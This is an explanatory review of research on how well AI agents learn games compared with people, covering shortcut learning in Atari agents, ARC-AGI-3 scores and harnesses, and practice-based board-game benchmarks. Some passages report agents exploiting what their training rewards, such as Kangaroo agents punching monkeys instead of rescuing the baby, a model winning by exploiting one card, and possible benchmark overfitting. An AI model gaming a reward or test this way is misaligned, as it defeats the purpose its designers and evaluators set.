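The 10-minute milestone is harder to test because it requires games that nobody has designed or tuned an agent for. Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) offer a way to produce such games in *PlayTrain*. A person describes a game in a few sentences, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes it as a small program. People can play the game in a web browser, and agents can train on the same file. Samuel Gershman, one of the four people who set the Frostbite challenge, also worked on *PlayTrain*.

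They paid 20 people to play eight of these games for 100 seconds each, with instructions only about the controls. Seven of the games were copies of existing ones, including Breakout, Seaquest and the phone game Flappy Bird. The eighth was based on VVVVVV, in which the player flips gravity to get past obstacles, so all eight may have been familiar to some players. They then trained two standard kinds of agent, PPO and IMPALA, and looked for the point at which the agents' scores reached the human average.

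At least one of the two agents matched people in six of the eight games, but neither did in Caveflyer or VVVVVV. In Flappy Bird only PPO learned to play, and it matched people after a million steps. In Coinrun only IMPALA matched people, after 81 million steps. Even if people saw 60 steps a second, 100 seconds of play is 6,000 steps, so the agents needed roughly 170 times as much play in Flappy Bird and 13,500 times as much in Coinrun.

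These ratios exaggerate the distance between people and the best learners. PPO and IMPALA date from 2017 and 2018 and were not designed to learn from little play, and Truong and colleagues did not tune them for any game. BBF or EfficientZero would probably have needed much less play. EMPA had come within a factor of ten of people on most of its 90 games, but it relied on a ready-made language for describing the games' rules. No agent that learns from the screen alone has yet been shown to match a novice on an arbitrary new game in 10 minutes.

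PlayTrain also includes a copy of Frostbite and a second version that has the same rules but is set in a jungle. A person who had played one would be able to play the other immediately. But Truong and colleagues trained a separate agent on each, so their results do not show whether an agent trained on the copy of Frostbite could play the jungle version.

### New goals without retraining

Lake and colleagues expected that a DQN would have to retrain for each of their eleven other goals, such as catching the most fish or finishing just under 300 points. BBF learns faster, and if researchers rewarded it for fish instead of points, it would in principle need only another two hours of play and ten hours of computing. But a person who already plays Frostbite can start chasing fish without further practice, and the goals were meant to test this ability.

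An agent with a learned simulator ought to do better. EASimulus and DreamerV3 practise entirely on imagined play, so researchers could replace the part that predicts points with one that predicts fish, then let the agent practise again without playing the real game. The agent would still need this retraining, which would work only if the simulator had captured the events that mattered. For example, an agent that rarely gets past the first igloo cannot have learned what the polar bear does on the fourth level. EfficientZero would need deeper changes, because it compares lines of play using a sum made up entirely of predicted game points and a value learned from them.

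Evolution can select for any goal that a program can measure, even one unrelated to the score. Such and colleagues demonstrated this on a maze in which heading straight for the exit leads into a dead end. Evolution that rewarded closeness to the exit got stuck there, as did DQN. The researchers then ignored the reward and selected networks that ended up in places where earlier networks had not, and this version found the exit. But they had to evolve new networks to change the goal, since each finished network has only the goal it was evolved for.

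Another family of agents takes the goal as an input. The best known is the Decision Transformer, a 2021 design that learns from recorded games rather than its own play. Researchers label each moment in the recordings with the number of points the player went on to score, and the network learns to predict the player's next move from that number and the recent screens and moves. A user can then enter a number, and the network imitates players who went on to score that many points.

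This is very close to one of Lake and colleagues' goals. Suppose someone asks for 300 points at Frostbite. The network starts by choosing moves that players made when they went on to score 300 more points. If Bailey lands on a white floe worth 10 points, the program lowers the target to 290. When the target reaches zero, the network should play like someone who scored nothing more, perhaps by keeping Bailey on the shore until the cold kills him. Someone could aim for the lowest possible score by asking for zero from the start. Neither request requires retraining the network.

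In the original tests, which covered four Atari games but not Frostbite, the score achieved tended to rise with the score requested. In 2022, a multi-game version learned from recordings of dozens of Atari games and played them at close to human level with a single network, a clear step beyond DQN. But this version used the score input mainly to get strong play. The network predicted which scores were likely and the system favoured the high ones, so the user no longer chose a target.

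Even as a way to get high scores, the method has a mixed record. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared the Decision Transformer on 52 Atari games with other learners that use recorded play, including one that copies the recorded moves and has no target score. In eight of the games, the Decision Transformer clearly beat the copier in Asteroids and Bank Heist, clearly lost to it in Alien, Asterix and Battle Zone, and was about level with it in the other three. These figures measure how high the agents scored, not how closely they hit a requested score, as the Frostbite goal would require.

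A requested score also covers few of the eleven goals. It can specify "as low as possible" and "just under 300", and perhaps "beat a friend by a little" if someone else estimates the friend's score. It can't specify staying alive, reaching the furthest level, touching every floe exactly once or teaching the game to a beginner, because a player can finish with the same score whether or not he does any of these. Researchers could label recordings with the fish caught or the seconds survived, but they would have to think of each goal before training. Lake and colleagues expected a human player to cope with goals first mentioned after the player had learned the game. To do the same, an agent would have to accept goals in an open-ended form such as ordinary sentences, which language models can at least process.

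## Do agents that score well understand the game?

In 2016 Lake and colleagues predicted that changing how a game's objects look would ruin a trained DQN's play. Standard Atari testing can't check this, because the agent is trained and tested on the same game. Sticky actions catch a program that has memorised its moves, but the objects still look and behave as they did in training. If two things on the screen always move together, an agent can follow either of them and get the same score.

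Learning a rule that works only because of such a coincidence is called shortcut learning. To detect it, researchers have to change the game so that the coincidence no longer holds, then have the agent play the new version without further training.

### A raised paddle and a busier road

In an early test of this kind, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (*Schema Networks*, 2017) trained A3C, a model-free successor to DQN, on a version of Breakout made by the company Vicarious, then moved the paddle up by a few pixels. With the raised paddle, A3C averaged 0.6 points and Vicarious's own program, the Schema Network, averaged 41. The Schema Network plans backwards from a reward using learned rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball meets the paddle, and these rules still hold when the paddle is raised.

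The result is weaker than it looks. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, less than an hour of play, and Kansky and colleagues give no score for it on the ordinary version, so nobody can tell how much raising the paddle lowered its score. The Schema Network was also given the objects as input, as EMPA later was. When A3C received similar information about the objects, its average score rose to 11.

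Many Atari cartridges came with alternative modes, designed to keep players interested rather than to test AI. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames and tested it on other modes. In one mode of Freeway, everything looks the same but some cars speed up and slow down. DQN averaged 31 crossings in the default mode and 16 in this one, while a DQN trained on the new mode reached 30. In a mode with faster and more numerous vehicles, the DQN trained on the default mode averaged 0.2 crossings, fewer than the 5 an agent gets by repeating a single action. In Space Invaders, making the shields slide from side to side cut the score from 699 to 259, although a DQN trained on that mode scored 754.

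In two of the Freeway modes, the transferred score rose early in training and then fell while DQN was still improving at the default game. This is typical of overfitting, in which a network fits details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Farebrother and colleagues tried two standard remedies: dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a penalty on large weights. These raised the score from 0.2 to 5.8 in the busier Freeway mode but lowered it from 43 to 31 in a Breakout mode with invisible bricks.

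Continued training on the new mode worked better. In H.E.R.O., a network that had learned the default game with these remedies scored 4,105 after another 50 million frames on a harder mode, while a network that started there from random weights scored 1,425. The first network had therefore learned something reusable, but it had also trained for twice as long in total, and the extra 50 million frames are about 230 hours of play.

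### Watching the wrong paddle

Even in Pong, which has only three moving objects, DQN's successors learned a shortcut. The console controls the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball up and down. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) showed that agents can learn to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball.

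Suppose the opponent returns the ball from a height of 40, and the ball bounces off an edge and reaches the agent's side at a height of 120. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle has followed the ball to about 120 by then, so an agent that copies the paddle's height will be in the right place. If the opponent's paddle stays at 40, the agent will go to 40 and miss. Ordinary training doesn't favour following the ball over copying the paddle, since both earn the same points.

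When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent in Pong, an agent that had been winning could no longer catch the ball. The usual way of inspecting a network, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affect its choice, had not revealed this dependence on the opponent. It had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player. The Q-values that Mnih and colleagues published for a Pong rally have the same limitation. They rise and fall at the right moments, but they would do so whether the network was following the ball or the opponent.

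### Easier games, lower scores

A player who understands a game can still lose at a harder mode, so in 2025 the same group at the Technical University of Darmstadt tested agents mainly on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder, for a person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* describes HackAtari, a set of more than 224 variations on over 33 games. The researchers didn't have the games' source code, so their software changes values in the console's memory during play. In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball is heading for the agent, because the software keeps writing the opponent's old position back into memory.

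The main comparison covered 17 games and 32 variations. Six kinds of agent that learn from the screen, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, had each trained for 200 million frames on the ordinary games, with sticky actions. All six had significantly lower average scores on the variations.

The researchers then tested people on 15 games, with one variation of each. Each person played one game, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, 15 minutes on the ordinary version and 15 minutes on the altered one. In total, 160 people finished. The appendix gives the number analysed as 128, after exclusions for reasons such as technical problems, but the main text gives 134. Either way, there were only about nine people per game.

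The table gives average scores on the ordinary and altered versions. The agents' averages leave out their highest and lowest quarters of games.

| Game and change | DQN | DQN, altered | IMPALA | IMPALA, altered | People | People, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amidar: different player character | 867 | 71 | 1,215 | 205 | 115 | 360 |
| Asterix: player becomes Obelix | 10,212 | 3,812 | 3,543 | 240,218 | 1,358 | 20,384 |
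| Bank Heist: two banks become police cars | 1,064 | 0 | 388 | 0 | 269 | 242 |
| Bowling: only the top two pins | 34 | 41 | 45 | 62 | 110 | 192 |
| Boxing: player is red | 92 | −2 | 94 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 | 4 | 303 | 76 | 8 | 10 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 27 | 0 | 33 | 35 | 18 | 36 |
| Frostbite: ice stands still, in line | 5,431 | 198 | 281 | 0 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
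| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 | 19 | 6,244 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 | 602 | 3,652 | 631 | 997 | 674 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 | −15 | 9 | 6 | −15 | −12 |
| River Raid: shooting only when necessary | 14,030 | 757 | 17,421 | 1,656 | 2,407 | 13,223 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 | 268 | 951 | 0 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 11,514 | 8,252 | 238 | 287 |
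| Star Gunner: no mountains | 59,269 | 50,838 | 166,881 | 171,169 | 2,436 | 2,937 |

DQN outscored people in 14 of the 15 unaltered games. People outscored DQN in 13 of the altered games, though only narrowly in Boxing, Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. By the researchers' measure, people improved greatly in 11 games and clearly in two more, but did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA handled the changes best of the six agents, but it still lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

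The researchers measured the change relative to random play, because some variations change how many points are available:

change = [(altered score − random altered score) − (ordinary score − random ordinary score)] ÷ |ordinary score − random ordinary score|

In Asterix, random play scores about nine times as much when the player becomes Obelix, so a higher raw score doesn't necessarily mean better play.

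The colour changes partly support Lake and colleagues' prediction, since their effect depended on which object changed. DQN's network receives only brightness, so a red boxer appears as a different shade of grey, and this turned a 92-point win into a narrow loss. In Breakout, DQN scored 4 with a red paddle and ball but 144 when the researchers made all the bricks red instead, slightly more than in the ordinary game.

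### Pong and Frostbite up close

In Pong, a score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and random play scores −20.6. DQN normally scored 19, which is 39.6 points better than random. Against the lazy enemy it scored −15, only 5.6 points better than random, so its advantage over random play shrank by 86%. PPO and two variants of DQN fell just as far, from between 18 and 20 to between −15 and −18. IMPALA started lower, at 9, but kept nearly all of its score.

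People's scores rose from −15.2 to −12.2, or +55% on the same formula. That is only three points in a game of 21, and people were still losing badly. The 95% interval around their score on the altered game runs from −17 to −6. The altered Pong shows that most of the agents had depended on the opponent's paddle. It doesn't show that people with half an hour's practice are good at Pong, because DQN without its shortcut played about as well as they did.

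The Frostbite result is much more striking. In the altered version, the ice floes form straight columns and don't move, so a player no longer has to time each jump. People's average rose from 1,373 to 7,540, well above the 4,335 that DeepMind's tester scored on the ordinary game. DQN averaged 5,431 on the ordinary game but 198 on the altered one. Its strongest variant, Munchausen DQN, fell from 8,349 to 28.

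The paper doesn't explain how the agents failed. They may have learned to jump when ice drifted into a certain position, and in the altered game the ice never drifts there. Random play also earned 8 points instead of 71, so the first points are harder to score by luck when the ice doesn't move. A person sees where the ice is, walks to it and jumps. Exactly how much people improved is uncertain, since the interval for their score in the altered game runs from 1,369 to 15,306, but even its lower end is far above every agent's score.

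This test is less demanding than the eleven alternative goals in the Frostbite challenge, because the goal stays the same and the game gets easier. A player who failed it would have little chance at goals such as catching the most fish or stopping just short of 300 points.

### How much follows from this?

The HackAtari study concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently learn shortcuts. Several features of the study make the gap between agents and people look wider than it probably is.

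The researchers chose the 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and people were expected to do well. The 10 failures in 15 therefore don't show how likely IMPALA is to fail on some other small change. Agents handled several of the remaining variations without trouble. PPO, for example, did better in Amidar when all the enemies were changed into pigs, and four of the six agents did better in Star Gunner when the bomber was held still.

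People also had advantages that the agents lacked. They always played the altered version last, after 25 to 30 minutes of practice, and nobody played the ordinary version twice, so it's unclear how much of their improvement came from practice alone. They also read a description of the game, and the sample page for Freeway even included the change, which was that all the cars had stopped. Practice and instructions may account for small gains like the one in Pong, but they probably don't account for a fivefold gain in Frostbite, and they can't explain why the agents got worse.

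In some games, the change took away the points the agents had learned to collect. Agents in Kangaroo earned their high scores by punching monkeys, and largely ignored the baby kangaroo the player is supposed to rescue. Without the monkeys, no agent averaged more than 81 points, while people climbed up to the baby. Removing the enemies from Seaquest had a similar effect, because the agents had relied on shooting them. These agents had not learned to play as the designers intended, but they had done what their training rewarded. In ordinary Kangaroo, for example, PPO scored 13,525 points, more than four times the tester's score.

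The strongest objection is that a network trained only on ordinary Pong has no evidence that the ball matters more than the opponent's paddle. People attend to the ball because they have known about balls since childhood. As with learning speed in Frostbite, the comparison mixes prior knowledge with the learning method. The failures are good evidence that a high score doesn't imply a human-like grasp of the game, but weak evidence that the learning method couldn't acquire one from more varied experience. A footnote defines intelligence, for the paper's purposes, as adapting to simplifications that people handle easily and deep agents fail at. This definition goes further than the data allow, because it settles in advance whether deep agents are intelligent.

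IMPALA is also a partial exception. Its average score on the variations across all 17 games stayed above that of the human tester. The researchers suggest that its network design, its way of gathering experience from many copies of a game, or its smoother updates might explain this. The network's role is hard to judge because PPO used the same network as DQN according to the paper's main text, but one in the style of IMPALA's according to the appendix. If the appendix is right, the network alone doesn't protect an agent, since PPO's performance collapsed in most of the games.

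### Giving the agent objects

Another possible remedy is to give agents some of the knowledge that people bring to a game. Delfosse and colleagues built agents called SCoBots, which work in steps that a person can inspect. A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and colours, and calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, then uses these numbers to pick an action. In nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as networks that learned from pixels for the same 20 million frames.

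Because each step is readable, a researcher can see the shortcut in Pong and remove it. Deleting the distance between the two paddles from the agent's list of relations forced it to use the ball, which corrected the problem. But this fix requires someone who already knows which relation is misleading. The list of objects also came from software that reads the console's memory, so the agent did not have to learn to find objects in a picture.

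HackAtari tested several agents, including one whose input marked only the objects' positions. In Boxing with a red player, that agent scored 96, the same as in the ordinary game, while PPO learning from pixels dropped from 99 to −1. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, PPO scored 4 and the position-only agent scored 256. The position-only agent even beat the lazy enemy in Pong by 12 points.

Changes to the rules hurt performance much more. The two agents that received lists of objects scored about 2,800 and 1,900 in ordinary Frostbite, but 60 and 70 when the ice stood still. Receiving the floes' positions did not help agents that had trained only on moving floes. SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games, the best record in the study, but they often started with lower scores. In Breakout they scored about 21 points before and after the change, while PPO had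 scored 391 before it.

Representing a game as objects therefore gives an agent the part of human knowledge that helps it see, but not the part that helps it work out what to do when the rules change. The Schema Network and EMPA coped with new layouts because they also learned rules and planned with them.

### Training on many versions

The most direct answer to the objection about training is to train agents on altered games. If the opponent in Pong sometimes stands still, following its paddle no longer works well, so training favours following the ball. This was hard to do when agents had to train for days on a slow emulator.

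In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) cut much of the training time by rewriting 45 Atari games from scratch so that thousands of copies run at once on a single graphics processor. An agent that learns from pixels can make 100 million decisions, about 77 days of play, in an average of 32 minutes. Researchers can also edit the rules directly, which was often impossible with HackAtari because it works by changing the console's memory. For example, they can move the ladders in Kangaroo or penalise punching.

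The researchers first repeated the earlier test by training PPO on 15 of the rewritten games, for 10 million decisions each, and running it on altered versions without further training. Its scores fell on most of the changes, including some that made the game simpler. This supports the 2025 result on new software and with a wider range of changes, although the evidence comes largely from the same group and covers only one kind of agent.

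Delfosse and colleagues say that training on randomly varied games now takes little compute, but they report no agent trained that way. Farebrother's experiments suggest that such training would help to some degree, since a DQN that kept learning on a new mode often did better than one that started from scratch. The benefit may be limited, though, because the same team tried several methods designed to make networks adapt quickly to new tasks, and none gave a positive result on Atari modes.

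Delfosse and colleagues warn that some variations change a game's goal or best strategy, so a lower score on them need not mean that the agent had relied on a shortcut. The HackAtari study acknowledges that agents may also come to fit the published variations. A fair test would need variations that nobody had used in training, a rule the Alberta group proposed for whole games in 2012.

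## Can the general models of 2026 learn an unfamiliar game?

The agents that failed on altered Atari games had started from random weights and trained on one game. General models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude start a new game after much broader training. In the first stage, called pre-training, developers train a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, and usually train it on images as well. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, teach the model to reason through problems step by step. By the time it plays a new game, it has processed many descriptions of keys, doors, enemies and levels.

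The network's design is at least as generic as DQN's. It is usually a transformer, an architecture from 2017 that developers use for text, images and code. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), these models kept improving for years simply because developers added data and computing power. Nobody wrote rules about objects into them, whereas Tsividis and colleagues did so for EMPA. But the models don't start from scratch, and Lake and colleagues had said that people never do either. The question is now whether a generic design can learn enough elsewhere to pick up a new game quickly, rather than whether it can learn a game from nothing.

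### The recall problem

Atari games are no longer a good test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The web is full of manuals, walkthroughs and research papers about them, and a language model has probably processed many of these. A manual gave human newcomers to Frostbite a large head start, and a model that plays the game well may be drawing on the same text. Its score therefore doesn't show that it could learn a game nobody has described.

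Recall can also be hard to spot. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems with puzzles, gave Google's Gemini 3 some grids of numbers from an earlier test. The prompt didn't name the test or say that the numbers stood for colours, but in its written reasoning the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the test does. ARC Prize concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. It also suspected that developers had, by accident or on purpose, trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, leaving little to work out during the test.

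One way around this is to keep the game secret, as the research group Epoch AI does in *Mystery Game Puzzles*. It also withholds the prompts and the models' answers. Other researchers choose an obscure game or write new ones.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize wrote 135 new games for ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The prompt for AI models contains little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The player has to find out what the keys do, what the objects are and what counts as winning.

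The designers wanted players to need only the kind of knowledge that Lake and colleagues attributed to infants: simple geometry and physics, and the understanding that objects persist and collide and that some things pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. If a single program that solved two games was less than half as long as two separate solutions, the games were probably too alike. They aimed for levels that random play would win less than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed some luck on the easy first level.

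Twenty-five of the games are public, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for a competition. ARC Prize made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so training on the public games is of limited help.

### Scoring against people

The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. For each completed level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

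A level can't count for more than 115%. In ARC Prize's examples, where the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. This is much stricter than the test Tsividis and colleagues applied to EMPA, since a learner within a factor of ten of people could score as little as 1%.

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each. An AI takes 10 actions on each of the first two levels and 20 on each of the next two, then fails the last. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15, or about 32%. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

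*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco to set the baseline. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per game solved, and had one attempt at each game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level.

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The baseline for a late level leaves out everyone who got stuck earlier, so an AI that scores 100% has done better than most people in the study would have.

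### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, models failed most often that spring by building a false theory of the game around a correct observation, such as that a key rotated an object.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000, or roughly $475 per game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for the same model, at a cost of about $19,000. The two runs used different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game's screens to the model, returns its moves and determines what it can remember between moves.

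In the Standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features of the developer's own service to keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and to condense the history when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for both features in July. With them, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

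According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied at the time that its official scores left out features specific to one company to keep the comparison fair. By September it was publishing both kinds of score. It announced its results for the year on 4 December 2026, and Faisal (2026) summarises them in *ARC Prize 2026*. The table combines them with the September scores and ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
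| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness Fable 5.2 used to score 97.7%, but the score is too high to have come from the standard one. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, less than eight months after the launch.

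The harness affects the score more than the amount of reasoning does. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The Standard harness suits comparisons between models because it treats every company's model alike. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a puzzle game remembers what they were thinking a move ago. The choice hardly changes the overall conclusion, though. If a model completed every level, a score of 81.2% would correspond to about 11% more actions than the human baseline.

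### Is it learning during the game?

Recall is a much less likely explanation for these scores than it would be for a good score at Frostbite, but developers could still have prepared their models in other ways. They can generate thousands of games in the same style and train on them, which ARC Prize calls domain-specific overfitting. ARC Prize discourages this by giving official models no tools designed for the test, but it can't inspect how a company trained its model. The 55 games in these results also pass through the companies' servers, and ARC Prize accepts the small risk that they leak.

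The competition gives a partial check, because entrants run their systems offline on the 55 games that ARC Prize guards most closely. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an openly available Chinese model and one graphics processor for nine hours. The system did not update the model's weights on the test games. It tested its guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions, then saved the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Frieder had prepared the system for this kind of game, but it still had to work out each game's rules while playing.

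GPT-6 Astra worked in a similar way. ARC Prize found that it wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had made models do this explicitly in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. The harness scored about 99% only on the public games, where anyone can score 100% by replaying recorded human moves, so the score is weak evidence of how well it would do on new games.

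The method closely resembles EMPA's, except that EMPA's designers supplied the rule language and a list of objects. The language models learned in training to write rules as programs, and they work from a grid of colours. The grid is still much easier to read than an Atari picture, and the games don't test timing because nothing moves between turns. Each game also has only one way to win, so ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model could switch to a different goal, as the Frostbite challenge required.

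### Does practice help?

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models can get better at a complicated game over days of practice, rather than learn a puzzle within a few hundred actions. The models repeatedly play the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and a player can achieve up to 21 objectives. The models receive the rulebook, so they only have to learn how to play well.

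Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement, even over 30 playthroughs, and completed far fewer objectives than the 20 an experienced human player completes. Most of their trouble came from fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round, which allows around 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and managed fewer than eight rounds. They also kept to a few types of deck, although the best deck may score twice as much as the worst. A detailed strategy guide added only two to three and a half objectives, so poor note-taking was not their only problem.

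Epoch has since changed the method, which Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* sets out. A model now plays ten times, and only the better of its last two playthroughs counts. To measure learning, Epoch compares this with a run in which the model has just two playthroughs and both count:

learning score = best of the last two after eight practice playthroughs − best of two with no practice

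In July, the reported learning scores were around zero or negative, meaning practice didn't help. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five of 21 objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two to three. A gain of five is substantial, though the gains depend on the setting.

GPT-6 Astra's scores rose more abruptly. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that it had reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, which let it avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player in Epoch's study had used the same card. Epoch then banned the card to measure broader skill rather than the discovery of one trick. Even so, the best models now average more than the median of the study's 13 human players, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers with varying experience of the game.

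DQN learned by changing its weights, but a language model playing *Earthborne Rangers* keeps the same weights throughout and can retain what it learns only as text, in its notes or in summaries of earlier play. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, found in July that models left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes. Epoch decided not to make the models tidy their notes because it considers note-keeping part of the skill it wants to measure.

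### Writing a program to play

In Frostbite, unlike in a board game, the ice keeps drifting while the player thinks. A DQN chooses 15 moves a second, while a large language model may need several seconds to choose one. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how far ahead a model must plan to make up for this delay. If a model takes L seconds to reply, it needs at least L seconds of moves already queued, or the player will stand idle while it thinks. Its reply must also contain at least L seconds of new moves, or the queue will shrink. The model therefore has to plan at least 2L seconds beyond the last picture it saw. With a delay of three seconds, that is six seconds, by which time a Pong opponent may well have returned the ball.

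The Arcade Learning Environment avoids the problem by waiting for the agent's command, but a half-hour game would still need 27,000 replies from the model. The model can avoid both problems by studying recordings of earlier attempts and writing a program that turns each screen into a move. It can think for minutes between games, and the program reacts in a fraction of a second during play.

Qiu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 170 tasks in 34 games that kept running while the agent thought. The agents knew the goal and the controls but saw only the screen. A small model trained to choose moves during play made 30.9% progress on average. A larger model instead wrote programs to play the games and revised them over at most eight one-minute attempts. The programs averaged 47.8% and beat the small model in all five categories of game. The comparison somewhat favours the programs,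 because their score is the best of up to eight attempts, while the small model had one three-minute attempt. Model size doesn't seem to explain the gap. On a subset of 31 tasks, the larger model did no better than the small one when it chose moves directly, and its programs did better than its direct play on 20.

*Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) had already used language models to write programs that played three Atari games. The model received a record of each attempt and a comment on the score, then revised its Python code.

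| Game | Written program | DQN | PPO | Human reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 19 | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 353 | 302 | 443 | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 | 1,383 | 939 | 1,669 |

The best programs appeared after 10 to 20 revisions. If each revision used one short recording and one full playthrough of about 4,000 steps, the total is under 100,000 steps per game, while DeepMind's DQN made 50 million decisions. Writing the programs took 36 to 91 minutes, while training the DQNs took 10 to 27 hours. However, Kuang and colleagues note that a highly optimised reinforcement learning program can reach about 450 in Breakout in 33 minutes.

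Human knowledge contributed a good deal to these scores. The programs received the positions, sizes and speeds of objects instead of pixels. The researchers wrote starter code for each game, and for Breakout they included a function for aiming at valuable bricks and digging tunnels, though DQN had learned to dig tunnels without help. The model did learn some things from play, such as the exact position of the right-hand wall, which it inferred from where the ball bounced. But Pong and Breakout are among the most thoroughly described games, so the study can't show which things the model worked out and which it already knew.

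*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on less familiar games. Each year, Tsinghua University in Beijing holds a contest in which entrants write programs to play a new game against each other. The study used 12 of these games and 1,920 programs that people had written for them. The agents received the rules, played up to 128 small matches against opponents they chose, and could test their programs against the whole field 16 times.

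Claude Opus 5.5 finished first in six of the 12 games. No agent came first in the other six, which mostly had longer and more complicated rules, and this suggests that finding good strategies in complicated games is still difficult for these agents. In Dorado, a game of mining and fighting, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 rose from 41st to second place through revisions. It stopped counting dead miners as if they still occupied a mine, kept track of when each mine was open, and concentrated its upgrades on two heroes. It also tried a team of four heroes and fell to 46th, then went back to its best version. Since the researchers supplied the rules and a sample program to help, this is closer to learning from a manual and practice than to ARC-AGI-3, where agents must discover the rules.

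### Two readings of the same results

Researchers who wanted machines to learn their own knowledge can reasonably claim these results as support for their view. In the 2017 debate, Botvinick and colleagues wanted agents to build their own models of the world, while Lake and colleagues doubted that training alone could give a network the knowledge people have. The general models acquired much of that knowledge by training on a very large amount of data with a generic architecture. They can work out the rules of a new game in about as many actions as a person needs.

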